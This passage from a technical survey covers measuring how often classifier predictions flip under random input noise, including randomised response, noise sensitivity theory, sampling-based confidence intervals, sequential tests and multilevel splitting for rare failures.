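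Random flips can also produce impossible combinations of separate features, such as a record marked "over 60" but not "over 40". The assessor can discard impossible copies and draw again, but this changes the error rates. For a 70-year-old and p = 0.1, redrawing reduces the chance that "over 40" changes from 10% to about 1%, because it can now change only if "over 60" changes too. The chance that "over 60" changes rises slightly, to 11%. If the real errors are in the recorded age, the assessor can perturb the age and recalculate both columns. Where there is no underlying variable to perturb, redrawing may be the best option, but the report should then give the resulting error rates.

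### Features of unequal importance

Features can differ in how often they are wrong and in how much the prediction depends on them. The probability that the prediction changes already accounts for the model's dependence on each feature, since every perturbed input goes through the model. It accounts for differences in error rates only if the assessor flips each feature at its own rate. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) uses such noise, with a separate flip probability for every bit.

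Sala, Kabir and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Fear the Bit Flips*, used separate rates to decide which features most need protection from storage errors. Their measure, the "same classification probability", is 1 − q(x) under bit-flip noise. One example uses a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature separately, with two features that each flip with probability 0.1. The first feature is slightly more informative and determines the prediction whenever the two disagree, so the prediction depends on it alone. Using four extra bits to protect the first feature raised the probability of an unchanged prediction from 0.900 to 0.991, while using them to protect the second left it at 0.900. The Hamming distance is the same for an error in either feature.

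Sala and colleagues also found that protecting a feature can make a prediction less stable. In the five-feature example, if the fifth feature of 11110 can no longer flip, the probability that the prediction changes rises from 4.7% to 5.2%, because an error in that feature could only have added a 1.

### Randomised response

In most applications the assessor has to guess the flip rates. Randomised response is an exception, because the noise is deliberate and its rate is known. It is a method of local differential privacy, in which people add noise to their own data before sharing it. To answer a yes/no question, a person reports the truth with probability 1 − p and the opposite with probability p. Doing this independently for every feature produces bit-flip noise.

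The privacy parameter ε determines the rate. A method satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two true values and any reported value, the probability of the report under one true value is at most e^ε times its probability under the other. For a yes/no answer this ratio is (1 − p)/p, so the smallest permitted flip rate is

p = 1/(1 + e^ε).

A flip rate of 10% corresponds to ε ≈ 2.2. If the person with features 11110 randomises all five answers at this rate, the classifier's prediction changes with probability 4.7%. Stronger privacy, with ε = 1, raises the flip rate to 27% and the probability of a changed prediction to 23%. The privacy loss adds up over the answers, so five answers at ε ≈ 2.2 each give a guarantee of only ε ≈ 11 for the whole record.

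For a question with m possible answers, the person reports the truth with probability e^ε/(m − 1 + e^ε) and each of the other answers with probability 1/(m − 1 + e^ε). The reported answer is always a valid category, but the noise increases with m. At ε = 2, the person reports the truth 88% of the time with two possible answers and 45% of the time with ten.

Zheng and Hu (2025), in *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, propose a way to predict how often a classifier will keep its prediction under such noise, without resampling the noise for every ε. They search for a box around x, with a range for each feature, in which the prediction stays the same. They then calculate the probability that the privacy noise keeps every feature inside its range. If the prediction is constant throughout the box, this probability is a lower bound on 1 − q(x).

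Their case studies use numerical features and compare the bound with the share of unchanged predictions among 2,000 noisy copies. For a stroke-prediction model with noise on age and body mass index, the bound was close to this share, especially for logistic regression. For a neural network that reads digits from 49 pixels, all with noise, the bound was far too low. With randomised response, the bound began to rise noticeably only once ε exceeded 6 per pixel. At that level, the privacy losses for the 49 pixels add up to nearly 300, so the image as a whole has almost no formal privacy.

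The gap arises partly because one box can't cover all the inputs that keep the prediction. The same is true for 11110, where fixing three of the four ones guarantees the prediction whatever happens to the other two features. Those three features all stay unflipped with probability 0.9³, which gives a lower bound of 72.9%. The true probability of an unchanged prediction is 95.3%, because the box leaves out every case in which at least one of the three flips but the input still has a majority of ones.

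The box can also contain inputs with a different prediction, because Zheng and Hu estimate how far it can extend by drawing uniform samples inside it and tolerate a different prediction in up to 1% of them. Privacy noise is usually not uniform, so it may land on such inputs more often than the samples did. The bound is strict only if the prediction is constant throughout the box.

### Averaging over random inputs

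Researchers in theoretical computer science have studied bit-flip noise for decades, mostly by averaging over inputs instead of examining one. The noise sensitivity of a classifier f at rate δ is the average flip probability over uniformly random inputs:

NS_δ(f) = P[f(x′) ≠ f(x)],

where every input x is equally likely and x′ is a copy of x in which each feature flips independently with probability δ.

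For two classes there is an exact formula. It is convenient to write the features and the classes as +1 and −1. For any set S of features, the product of their values depends only on whether the number of −1s in S is even or odd. Every two-class function of n binary features is a weighted sum of such products, called its Fourier or Fourier–Walsh expansion. If f̂(S) is the weight for the set S, then

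NS_δ(f) = ½ − ½ Σ (1 − 2δ)^|S| f̂(S)², summed over all sets S.

The proof starts from f(x)f(x′), which is 1 if the two predictions agree and −1 if they differ, so its average is 1 − 2NS_δ(f). Multiplying a feature by its noisy copy gives 1 with probability 1 − δ and −1 with probability δ, an average of 1 − 2δ. For a product of |S| features, the average is (1 − 2δ)^|S| because the bits flip independently. When f(x)f(x′) is expanded into these products, terms that combine two different sets average to zero over uniform inputs, which leaves the formula.

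The squared weights always add up to 1, so noise sensitivity depends on how much of that total belongs to large sets of features. For the five-feature classifier, 45/64 belongs to single features, 10/64 to sets of three and 9/64 to the set of all five. At δ = 0.1 the formula gives a noise sensitivity of 15.6%. This average is more than three times the flip probability at 11110, because 20 of the 32 possible inputs are one flip from the boundary and have a flip probability of 22.5%.

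*Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions And Applications to Percolation* (Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm, 2000) introduced the theory and used three functions that remain the standard examples. A dictator function returns the value of one feature, a majority function returns the more common value, and a parity function's output depends on whether the number of ones is even or odd. The table gives their noise sensitivity at δ = 0.01, with the average minimum flip distance for comparison.

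| Function | Average minimum flip distance | Noise sensitivity at δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 1 | 0.01 |
| Majority of 10,001 features | about 40 | about 0.064 |
| Parity of 100 features | 1 | about 0.434 |

Suppose each feature flips independently with probability δ = 0.01. A dictator classifier depends on one feature, so its prediction changes only if that feature flips. Parity changes whenever the number of flips is odd, which has probability ½(1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) for 100 features. This makes parity 43 times as sensitive to the noise as dictator, even though a single flip is enough to change either prediction at every input. For majority, the noise sensitivity approaches arccos(1 − 2δ)/π as the number of features grows. With 10,001 features, majority is more sensitive than dictator, even though an attacker would typically have to change about 40 features instead of one. The noise flips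 about 100 features, which is sometimes enough to change the result when the vote is close.

Benjamini and colleagues call a sequence of functions noise sensitive if, for any fixed noise rate, the original input becomes almost useless for predicting the class of the noisy copy as n grows. Parity has this property, and so does a less artificial function, which indicates whether a path of open links crosses a large random grid from left to right. They also prove that weighted majorities are stable, meaning that their noise sensitivity has an upper limit that shrinks to zero with the noise rate, regardless of the number of features or their weights. This result covers every linear classifier with yes/no features, including logistic regression with a fixed cut-off, but the limit holds only on average over uniform inputs.

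### A bound for every input

An average can hide fragile inputs. Gopalan, Nisan and colleagues (2015), in *Smooth Boolean functions are easy*, prove a bound that holds at every input. It uses the sensitivity s of a two-class function, which is the largest number of single-feature changes that alter the class at any one input. For every x and every δ up to ½,

q_δ(x) < 2δs.

To prove the bound, they flip t randomly chosen features one at a time. After i flips, n − i features remain unflipped, and flipping any one of at most s of them would change the class. The next flip therefore changes the class with probability at most s/(n − i). Summing over the t flips shows that the share of inputs at distance t with a different class is at most st/(n − t + 1). Averaging this over the random number of flips gives at most sδ/(1 − δ), which is no more than 2δs.

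The five-feature classifier has s = 3, since an input with exactly three ones changes class if any of them flips. At δ = 0.1, the stated bound is 60% and the intermediate bound is 33%. The actual probability that the prediction changes is 22.5% for the most fragile inputs and 4.7% for 11110. For parity, s equals n, so the bound is useless.

The bound is most informative when few features matter at any one input, even if the model uses many features overall. A decision tree that tests at most four features for each applicant has a sensitivity of at most 4, so at δ = 0.01 the flip probability is below 8% for every applicant. A direct argument gives a tighter bound here, because the prediction can change only if at least one of the tested features flips, which has a probability of at most about 3.9%.

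### Neural networks on random bits

Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023), in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, studied what happens as a network gets deeper. In their basic model, each layer has n neurons, and each neuron returns the sign of a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, as they often are before training.

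If a share v of the values entering a layer differs between x and x′, each neuron's output differs with probability

(2/π) arctan √(v/(1 − v)).

For v = 0.01 this is 0.064, the same as the limit for a large majority. In a very wide network, flipping 1% of the features changes about 6% of the outputs of the first layer, 16% of the second, 26% of the third, 34% of the fourth and 40% of the fifth. As layers are added, the share approaches 50%, where the outputs for x′ match those for x no more often than random guesses would.

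Jonasson and colleagues prove that such networks are noise sensitive if the depth increases without limit as the width grows, and stable if the depth stays bounded and the final output rule is stable. The result for deep networks also applies to single inputs. For any fixed x and any distance k from 1 to n − 1, about half of the inputs at distance k are in the other class, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows. This holds when the final rule reverses its output whenever all its inputs reverse, and it means that s_k(x) is close to ½ even for k = 1.

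This doesn't show that trained deep networks are equally fragile. Jonasson and colleagues describe their setting as fairly far from practice, because the networks are untrained and use sign functions, which are hard to train. They also find that strong enough correlations between the weights can make deep networks stable. Training creates correlations, though not necessarily of the kind they analyse.

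Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, generated uniformly random binary inputs, labelled them with a known function, then flipped each feature independently with probability p without changing the labels. They trained networks only on the noisy inputs and tested them on clean ones. When the function was a majority vote among a few of the features, transformers (the architecture behind most language models) did well. At modest noise rates, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs, an older type of network. Transformers could also learn the parity of 4 features out of 20, although many runs failed.

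With random functions of five to eight features, the transformers usually failed to learn the true function, even though their accuracy on new noisy inputs was close to the best possible. The function that best predicts the label from noisy features is often different from the true one. Suppose the label is 1 only if three features are all 1, and the noise rate is 25%. When all three noisy features are 1, the probability that all three were originally 1 is only 0.75³, or 42%, so the best prediction is always 0. A model that learns this rule has a flip probability of zero but misses every positive case.

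The best function for noisy inputs is typically simpler than the true one, meaning that fewer single-feature changes alter its output on average, and transformers tend to learn simple functions anyway. In a controlled test, Peters and colleagues built a function that was almost as accurate on noisy data as a much simpler one. The transformers learned the simpler one, and adding a term to the training objective that rewarded sensitivity let them learn the true function only for a narrow range of settings.

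Low flip probability after training on noisy data may therefore mean that the model has missed real distinctions, which is another reason to report accuracy on clean inputs as well. It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Peters and colleagues note that the effects they found require fairly high noise rates, and that they tested only independent flips on uniformly random inputs.

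### Why uniform inputs are not real data

Uniform inputs make the mathematics tractable, but they are very different from most real records. With 100 yes/no features, 96% of uniform inputs have between 40 and 60 ones, whereas few patients have 40 of 100 symptoms and few documents contain half the words in the dictionary. Real features also depend on one another, so most of the 2ⁿ combinations never occur.

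An average over uniformly random inputs can miss the cases that matter. Suppose a screening tool refers patients who have at least 5 of 100 symptoms. Practically every uniformly random input has far more than 5, so small amounts of noise almost never change the decision and the noise sensitivity is almost zero. For a real patient with 4 symptoms, bit-flip noise with p = 0.01 changes the decision with probability about 60%, mostly by adding a symptom the patient doesn't have.

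Worst-case results for uniform inputs need the same caution. Diochnos and colleagues show that an attacker who changes at most 3.04√n of each input's n features can raise a classifier's error rate from 1% to 99%. With 10,000 features, that is about 3% of them. The proof relies on inputs being spread uniformly over the set of all possible inputs, but real records may occupy only a small part of that set.

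Benjamini and colleagues note that their results also hold if each feature is 1 with some other fixed probability, as long as the features are independent. The results of Jonasson and colleagues for deep networks with independent weights hold for almost any distribution of inputs. To assess a particular model, however, averaging q(x) over real records, with flip rates that match the errors in the data, is more informative.

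## Estimating the flip probability by random sampling

The five-feature classifier has only 32 possible inputs, so an assessor can calculate its flip probabilities exactly. A classifier for photographs has far too many possible inputs for that, but the assessor can estimate the flip probability for an image by perturbing it at random many times and counting how often the prediction changes. This method is called simple Monte Carlo sampling, and it requires only the model's predictions. Six of the 15 evaluation methods in Zhao's survey use it, alone or as part of a larger procedure.

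### The basic procedure

The assessor first chooses the reference label, the neighbourhood, the perturbation distribution and the number of draws n. The assessor then records the prediction for x, draws n independent perturbed copies of x and runs the model on each. If k of the predictions differ from the reference label, the estimate of q(x) is k/n.

Each draw changes the prediction with probability q, independently of the others, so the number of changes k in n draws follows a binomial distribution. This holds for any deterministic classifier. The standard deviation of the estimate k/n is √(q(1 − q)/n), so halving it takes four times as many draws.

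### Exact intervals and Hoeffding's inequality

The Clopper–Pearson interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. For 95% confidence, its upper limit is the value of q at which the probability of k or fewer changes is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the value at which the probability of k or more changes is 2.5%. In repeated use, at least 95% of such intervals contain the true q. For the earlier example of 120 changes in 10,000 draws, the interval is about 1.0% to 1.4%.

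The exact method matters most when changes are rare. The common textbook interval, k/n plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard deviations, has zero width when k = 0, which wrongly implies that q is known to be exactly 0. The probability of seeing no change in n draws is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were 0.001, this would fall below 5% at n = 2,995, so 2,995 draws with no change support the claim q ≤ 0.001 at 95% confidence. This is a one-sided limit; the two-sided interval needs 3,688 draws to reach the same upper limit. As a rule of thumb, the one-sided 95% limit after n draws with no change is 3/n.

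The limit never reaches zero, however large n is. A model whose prediction changes for one in a million perturbations would still show no change in 2,995 draws 99.7% of the time.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler guarantee:

P(|k/n − q| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and ε to 0.01 gives n = 18,445, enough draws to put the estimate within one percentage point of the truth with 95% confidence, whatever q is. This number is useful for planning but larger than necessary when q is small, because the inequality allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at q = 0.5. If 1% of the 18,445 predictions change, the exact interval extends only about 0.14 points either side of the estimate. To support q ≤ 0.001 when no predictions change, a one-sided Hoeffding bound would need about 1.5 million draws instead of 2,995.

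### Testing against a limit

Often the assessor only needs to know whether q is below some limit κ. Mu and Lim (2025) use an exact binomial test for this in *Get Global Guarantees*. The p-value is the probability of seeing k or fewer changes if q were κ, and a small p-value is evidence that q is lower. For example, two changes in 30 draws give a p-value of 0.997 against a limit of 1%, which provides no support for the claim that q is below 1%.

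The closer q is to the limit, the more draws a test needs. By a standard formula that Mu and Lim quote, a test with 5% error rates on both sides needs about 3,100 draws to show that q is below 1% if q is 0.5%, but about 102,000 if q is 0.9%. The assessor doesn't know q beforehand, so may be tempted to keep sampling until the answer is clear.

### Why ordinary intervals fail when one stops early

Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the true flip probability is just above it, so the model should fail. The assessor passes the model if 2,995 draws produce no change in the prediction. Otherwise, the assessor continues to 4,742 draws and passes the model if there has been at most one change in total. If there have been more, the assessor continues to 6,294 draws and allows two. Each rule on its own would wrongly pass the model 5% of the time. Together they do so 9.4% of the time because the model has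 three chances to pass, and adding more checks raises the error further.

Mu and Lim (2024), in *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification*, increase the sample for each image until an exact test rejects on one side or the other. They report that at least 84.20% of inputs to a standard CIFAR-10 network have fewer than one adversarial example per 10,000 neighbours. They describe no correction for repeated testing, so the error rate for that figure is probably higher than the nominal one.

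The simplest remedy is to fix n in advance. An assessor who wants to look at the results three times can instead divide the 5% error equally among the looks, which moves the first look from 2,995 draws to 4,093.

### Sequential tests

In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020; published at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2021), Baluta, Chua and colleagues divide the error in a similar way. The user of their program, PROVERO, sets a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. The program should answer "yes" if the flip probability is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ. If the flip probability is between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

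PROVERO starts with tests that separate θ from 0 and θ + η from 1. These tests need few draws because the values are far apart. If neither test is decisive, the program halves both gaps and tests again with more draws, until the gaps have shrunk to η. The settings determine the maximum number of tests, and each test gets an equal share of δ.

In one example, the threshold θ is 0.1, η is 0.001, δ is 0.01 and the true probability is 0.3. PROVERO needs 4,246 draws, while the paper's baseline, which estimates the probability to within η/2, needs more than 55 million. This comparison overstates the saving, since Hoeffding's inequality would give the same accuracy as the baseline with about 10.6 million draws, and an exact test with a fixed sample size would separate 0.1 from 0.101 with about 2 million. PROVERO still needs far fewer draws than either because 0.3 is far from the threshold.

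For models that rarely fail, PROVERO can need more draws than a fixed sample. On networks for handwritten digits, with θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, it used 80,424 draws per image on average. A "yes" here supports only q ≤ 0.0011, because the tolerance is ten times the threshold. A fixed sample of about 10,600 draws would meet the same two error limits by answering "yes" when at most four draws change the prediction. PROVERO uses Chernoff bounds, which are related to Hoeffding's inequality, and here they are loose enough to cancel the benefit of stopping early. On three large ImageNet networks, PROVERO averaged between about 645,000 and 745,000 draws, but it could still handle these networks, while ERAN, a leading formal verifier, ran out of time on them.

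PRoA, the procedure that Zhang and colleagues designed for rotations, blurring and similar changes, uses an interval that stays valid whatever rule the assessor uses to stop. After n draws, the estimate is within

ε(n) = √[(0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n]

of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is an adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality. The freedom to stop at any time has a price. At 95% confidence, 18,445 draws give ±0.018 instead of ±0.01, and reaching ±0.01 takes about 62,900.

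PRoA draws a batch of transformed images, updates the estimate and recalculates ε(n). It repeats these steps until the whole interval lies above or below the required level (95% in the experiments) or it reaches a maximum number of draws. In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a maximum of 10,000 draws, it left 14 images undecided. On ImageNet, the average number of draws ranged from 2,420 for a ResNet under blurring, where most images failed clearly, to 9,950 for a vision transformer under changes in brightness and contrast.

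The ImageNet tests used an extreme confidence level, 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. At that level, an image needs about 6,900 draws to pass under the formula, even if none of them counts as a failure, whereas an exact test with a fixed sample size needs 449. An adaptive Hoeffding bound is therefore a poor choice if the assessor expects almost no prediction changes and can commit to a sample size.

PRoA also counts some perturbations that leave the predicted class unchanged as failures. A perturbed image passes only if every class probability moves by less than half the gap between the top two. If the original probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the limit is 0.15, so a perturbation that raises the leading class to 0.8 counts as a failure even though the prediction stays the same. The true probability of an unchanged prediction is therefore at least as high as the pass probability that PRoA estimates.

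*ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same adaptive bound to text-to-image models, with random typing errors in the prompt as perturbations. These models produce different images each time, so no single output can show whether an error mattered. ProTIP therefore generates a set of images from each version of the prompt, scores how well they match the original wording and tests whether the scores have dropped. This test also has early stopping rules. For one prompt, the paper reports that 70 to 100 perturbations were enough to support a robustness of at least 80%, but the formula requires 146 at 95% confidence even if no perturbation has any effect.

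### Comparing two models

To compare the stability of two models, an assessor should run both on the same perturbed inputs. Some perturbations are hard for any model, so using the same ones removes much of the random variation from the comparison. Suppose that out of 10,000 perturbations, 120 change model A's prediction and 90 change model B's, with 80 changing both. The models then differ on 50 perturbations, of which 40 affect only A and 10 affect only B. If the models were equally stable, each of the 50 would be as likely to affect A as B, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.00002.

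The estimated difference is 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 0.44. If the same totals had come from separate sets of perturbations, the interval would be about 0.02 to 0.58. The models' individual intervals overlap in both cases, so comparing them by eye is a poor test of whether the models differ.

Figures from different papers rarely allow such a comparison. Zhang and colleagues note in *PRBench* that the few earlier studies of training for probabilistic robustness each used a different set of evaluation metrics.

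### Testing many inputs

When the flip probability is averaged over a dataset, the precision of the estimate usually depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of perturbations. Suppose an assessor tests 100 images with 10,000 perturbations each. Ten images have a flip probability of 50% and the others never change, so the average is 5%. Treating the million predictions as independent gives an interval of about ±0.04 percentage points. But a different sample of 100 images could easily have contained seven or thirteen fragile ones, and the correct interval for the wider population of images is about ±3 percentage points. The assessor should calculate one estimate per image and base the interval on how much these estimates vary.

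Another summary is the share of inputs whose flip probability is below a limit. The test wrongly passes or fails some inputs, and Mu and Lim correct for this in both papers. If each test has an error rate of at most α in either direction and a share W of inputs passes, they put the true share between (W − α)/(1 + α) and W/(1 − α). The lower bound has a sign error and should be (W − α)/(1 − α), so theirs is valid but lower than necessary. For W = 90% and α = 5%, the corrected range is 89.5% to 94.7%, whereas theirs starts at 81.0%. Neither range includes the sampling error from the choice of inputs, which adds about ±2 points for 1,000 inputs.

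Claiming that every tested input is below the limit requires a stricter test for each input. If 1,000 inputs were all just above the limit, about 50 would pass a 5% test by luck. Dividing the 5% by 1,000 keeps the chance of any false pass below 5%. Each input then needs 9,899 draws with no prediction changes to support q ≤ 0.001, about 3.3 times the usual 2,995.

### The largest radius that passes

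An assessor can also fix a limit on q and look for the largest radius at which the model meets it. Baluta and colleagues call this radius the "adversarial hardness" and use a limit of 0.001. On 25 images per model, they compared this radius with the smallest perturbation that each of two strong attacks needed. The average correlation was about 0.86 for one attack and 0.84 for the other. These correlations show that, within a model, images that resist noise tend to resist attacks too. They don't show whether the measure ranks two models correctly, although Baluta and colleagues suggest using it to compare models.

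The search involves many tests, and any of them could produce a false pass. One solution is to list the radii in advance, start with the smallest and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5% error rate, because a false claim requires a false pass at the first radius that should have failed. A search that jumps between radii needs a correction for the number of tests. It can also miss failures, since q doesn't always rise with the radius. A small pocket of changed predictions close to x takes up a smaller share of a larger ball.

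### Robustness curves

A plot of the results at many noise levels is more informative than a single radius. Levene and Harris (June 2026) draw such plots in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, but for mean squared error rather than flip probability. They repeatedly add Gaussian noise to a test set, scaled to the spread of each numerical feature, and calculate the model's error each time. From these results they find the value that the error stays below with 95% probability. The robustness curve shows this value, divided by the error without noise, for noise levels from 0 to 1. The method treats the model as a black box.

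For classifiers, the squared error is the Brier score, which compares the predicted class probabilities with the true class. It does not measure the probability that the prediction flips. In a two-class problem, the score gets much worse when the probability of the correct class falls from 0.99 to 0.60, even though the prediction stays the same. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the prediction but barely affects the score.

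Dividing by the original error also makes accurate models look fragile. With noise on every numerical feature, the bound for the digit classifier reached twice its original error at a noise level of 0.15, while the bound for a heart disease classifier never quite reached twice its own. But the original error was 0.014 for the digit classifier and 0.106 for the heart disease classifier, so even at twice its original error, the digit classifier was far more accurate than the heart disease classifier without noise.

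Levene and Harris fit an S-shaped curve to each set of results and rank the datasets with an index that uses only the curve's shape, not its height. Their top-ranked model predicts cancer deaths from the calendar year, and its fitted error grows more than 90-fold at the highest noise level. The heart disease classifier, whose error less than doubles, ranks fourth of five. The curves are more useful than the index. For class changes, an assessor can plot the estimated q against the noise level, with an exact interval at each point.

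### Signs of a bad estimate

It is hard to tell from the figure alone whether an assessor chose the radius after seeing the results. If an assessor tries ten separate radii at which the model should fail a 5% test, the model can have up to a 40% chance of passing at least once. When a report uses an odd radius without explanation, readers have reason to ask for the results at nearby radii.

Clipping makes the noise smaller than its nominal size, which can mislead readers if the clipping isn't reported. The assessor can measure the perturbations after clipping and report their average length.

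Randomness inside the model can inflate the estimate. Some models add noise to their calculations by design, and others do so by accident because a training feature such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, is still active. Running the unperturbed input repeatedly can reveal this randomness. If the prediction differs from the reference in 3% of those runs, most of a 4% figure under perturbation comes from the model's randomness. PROVERO works with randomised models as long as each run is independent of earlier ones, but its answer then covers both sources of change.

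A percentage reported without an interval or a sample size may come from a very small sample. Even if none of 100 draws changes the prediction, the flip probability could still be almost 3%. Formal verifiers also need to report this information when they estimate probabilities by sampling. *BaB-prob* (2025), a formal verifier for networks under Gaussian noise, estimates some of its probabilities this way, and its paper reports confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems.

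Simple random sampling needs many draws when flips are very rare. Estimating a flip probability q with a standard deviation of 10% of its value takes about 100/q draws, or 100 million if q is one in a million. Researchers have therefore developed special methods for rare events, as well as faster estimates calculated from the model itself.

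## Estimating very small flip probabilities

Simple sampling needs 100 million draws to estimate a flip probability of 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10%, which takes a long time on a large network. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour to run 5 million perturbed images through a network with two million parameters. At that speed, 100 million draws would take about 20 hours for a single image, and estimating a flip probability of 10⁻⁹ with the same relative error would take more than two years.

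Adaptive multilevel splitting estimates a very small flip probability by replacing one rare event with a series of common ones. The basic idea goes back to work on particle transmission in the 1950s, and structural reliability engineers call a version of it subset simulation.

### How multilevel splitting works

Simple sampling records only whether the prediction changed, and ignores how close the other perturbations came to changing it. Splitting measures this with a margin score,

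s(x′) = the highest output for any other class − the output for the original class.

The score is negative as long as the prediction stays the same and reaches zero at the decision boundary. For any rising series of levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K with L_K = 0, the flip probability is a product of conditional probabilities:

q(x) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Each factor can be large enough to estimate from a modest sample, even if the product is tiny. The program chooses the levels as it runs:

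1. Draw N perturbed inputs from the perturbation distribution and calculate their scores.
2. Set the level at the score that a fraction ρ of the samples reach, usually 10%. If that score is above 0, set the level to 0.
3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of samples at or above the level.
4. If the running estimate is now below a threshold P_min, stop and return zero.
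5. Discard the samples below the level and draw N copies at random from the survivors.
6. Move each copy M times by small random steps that keep it at or above the level.
7. Go back to step 2, unless the level has reached 0.

The copies start as duplicates, so the moves in step 6 are needed to spread them out. These moves follow the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard way to sample from a distribution by taking small steps. With uniform noise, the program proposes a random step and accepts it if the new point is still in the neighbourhood and its score is high enough. Otherwise the copy stays where it is. With other noise, the program also rejects some steps towards less likely inputs. For example, under bit-flip noise with p = 0.1, if the score is high enough, the program always accepts flipping a feature back to its value in x, but accepts flipping one more feature away from x only one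 time in nine. After enough moves, the copies are distributed like fresh draws from the part of the perturbation distribution above the level.

### One flip in a million

With q = 10⁻⁶, ρ = 0.1 and N = 10,000, about 1,000 samples pass each level. After five levels the running estimate is 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵, and the samples come from the 1 in 100,000 perturbations with the highest scores. About 10% of these change the prediction, so the sixth level is 0 and the estimate is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. A simple random sample of 10,000 would have had a 1% chance of containing a flip.

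If the samples at each level were independent, the variance of the estimate divided by q² would be about 6 × 0.9/(0.1N) = 54/N, and the relative error, which is its square root, would be about 7%. Cérou and Guyader (2014) prove in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* that, for large N, choosing the levels during the run is as precise as fixing the best levels in advance.

With M = 1,000, the moves at each level take N × M = 10 million runs of the network, so six levels take about 60 million. Simple sampling needs about 185 million for the same precision, so splitting reduces the number of runs only threefold when the flip probability is one in a million. The reduction grows quickly for rarer flips, because each further factor of ten adds just one level. At q = 10⁻¹², splitting takes about 120 million runs and simple sampling about 100 trillion.

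### Webb's experiments

Webb and colleagues first used these settings on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The dataset comes with 500 properties that the network should satisfy, and formal verification can establish that 172 of them can be violated and the other 328 can't. Splitting found violations of all 172, but simple sampling with 10 billion draws missed 8. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with simple sampling.

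Both methods also returned zero for all 328 other properties, but they had to, since neither can return a positive estimate without finding a violation. The time comparison unfairly favors splitting where violations are common, because simple sampling would have needed far fewer than 10 billion draws for those properties. The eight missed properties are better evidence, because finding no violation in 10 billion draws suggests that each has a violation probability below about 3 in 10 billion.

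Changing N between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference in this test, but raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.25 or 0.5 biased the estimates for rare violations. With ρ = 0.5, an event with probability 10⁻⁶ needs 20 levels instead of six, so errors from imperfect moves can accumulate over more levels.

The next tests used images with uniform noise in an L∞ ball. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, the network had two hidden layers of 256 units. The splitting estimates matched those from simple sampling with 5 billion draws wherever flips were common enough to compare the two. On MNIST, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 has about four times as many input values and needed more moves. The CIFAR-100 test, on photographs in 100 classes, used the network with two million parameters. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate in that test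 and again agreed with simple sampling.

With that larger network, only 300 samples fit in memory at a time. By the formula above, a single run with N = 300 and six levels has a relative error of at least 42%. This is accurate enough to distinguish 10⁻⁶ from 10⁻⁸ but not from 2 × 10⁻⁶. Agreement with simple sampling is also weak evidence of accuracy for much rarer flips, where simple sampling can't be used as a check.

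The last experiment compared splitting with the certification method of Wong and Kolter (2018) on 50 MNIST images. Their method computes a region that contains every output the network can produce for inputs in the neighbourhood. If the prediction is the same throughout that region, the image is certified to have no adversarial examples within the radius; otherwise, the method is inconclusive. The share of certified images is therefore a lower bound on the share that are robust. The share for which splitting returns zero is an upper bound, because splitting finds actual adversarial examples whenever its estimate is positive.

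The certificate method ran out of memory at radii of 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.1 in the first 31 rounds of robust training. Splitting worked throughout, and its estimates showed that training against perturbations of up to 0.1 also made flips rarer at a radius of 0.2. At 0.3, flips started to become more common again after about 20 rounds.

### The last-particle method

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, reduce the cost by discarding only one sample at a time, the one with the lowest score. The program replaces it with a copy of another sample and moves the copy t times, always keeping it above the discarded score. It stops when even the lowest score is above zero. If this takes k − 1 replacements, the estimate is

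(1 − 1/N)^(k−1).

With perfect moves, the number of replacements follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/q), which makes an exact test possible. The assessor chooses a critical probability p_c and an error rate α, and the distribution gives a maximum number of steps. The classifier passes if the lowest score is still negative after that many steps. A classifier with q above p_c passes with probability at most α. With two samples and α = 1%, the maximum is 64 steps for p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ and 167 for p_c = 10⁻³⁰. Simple sampling would need 46 billion draws for the test at p_c = 10⁻¹⁰.

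Tit and colleagues put the computation at four orders of magnitude less than for Webb's method, comparing N = 2 and t = 50 with N = 1,000 and 1,000 moves. That is the saving per step. Reaching a probability of one in a million takes about 28 steps with two samples instead of six, so the saving over a whole run is closer to 4,000-fold.

It also reduces precision. With N = 2, the estimates are right on average, but this is because a few large ones offset many that are far too small. At q = 10⁻⁶, at least half of all runs would return 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ or less, which is more than 100 times too low. Two samples are enough for a pass/fail test, but reporting the probability itself requires many more.

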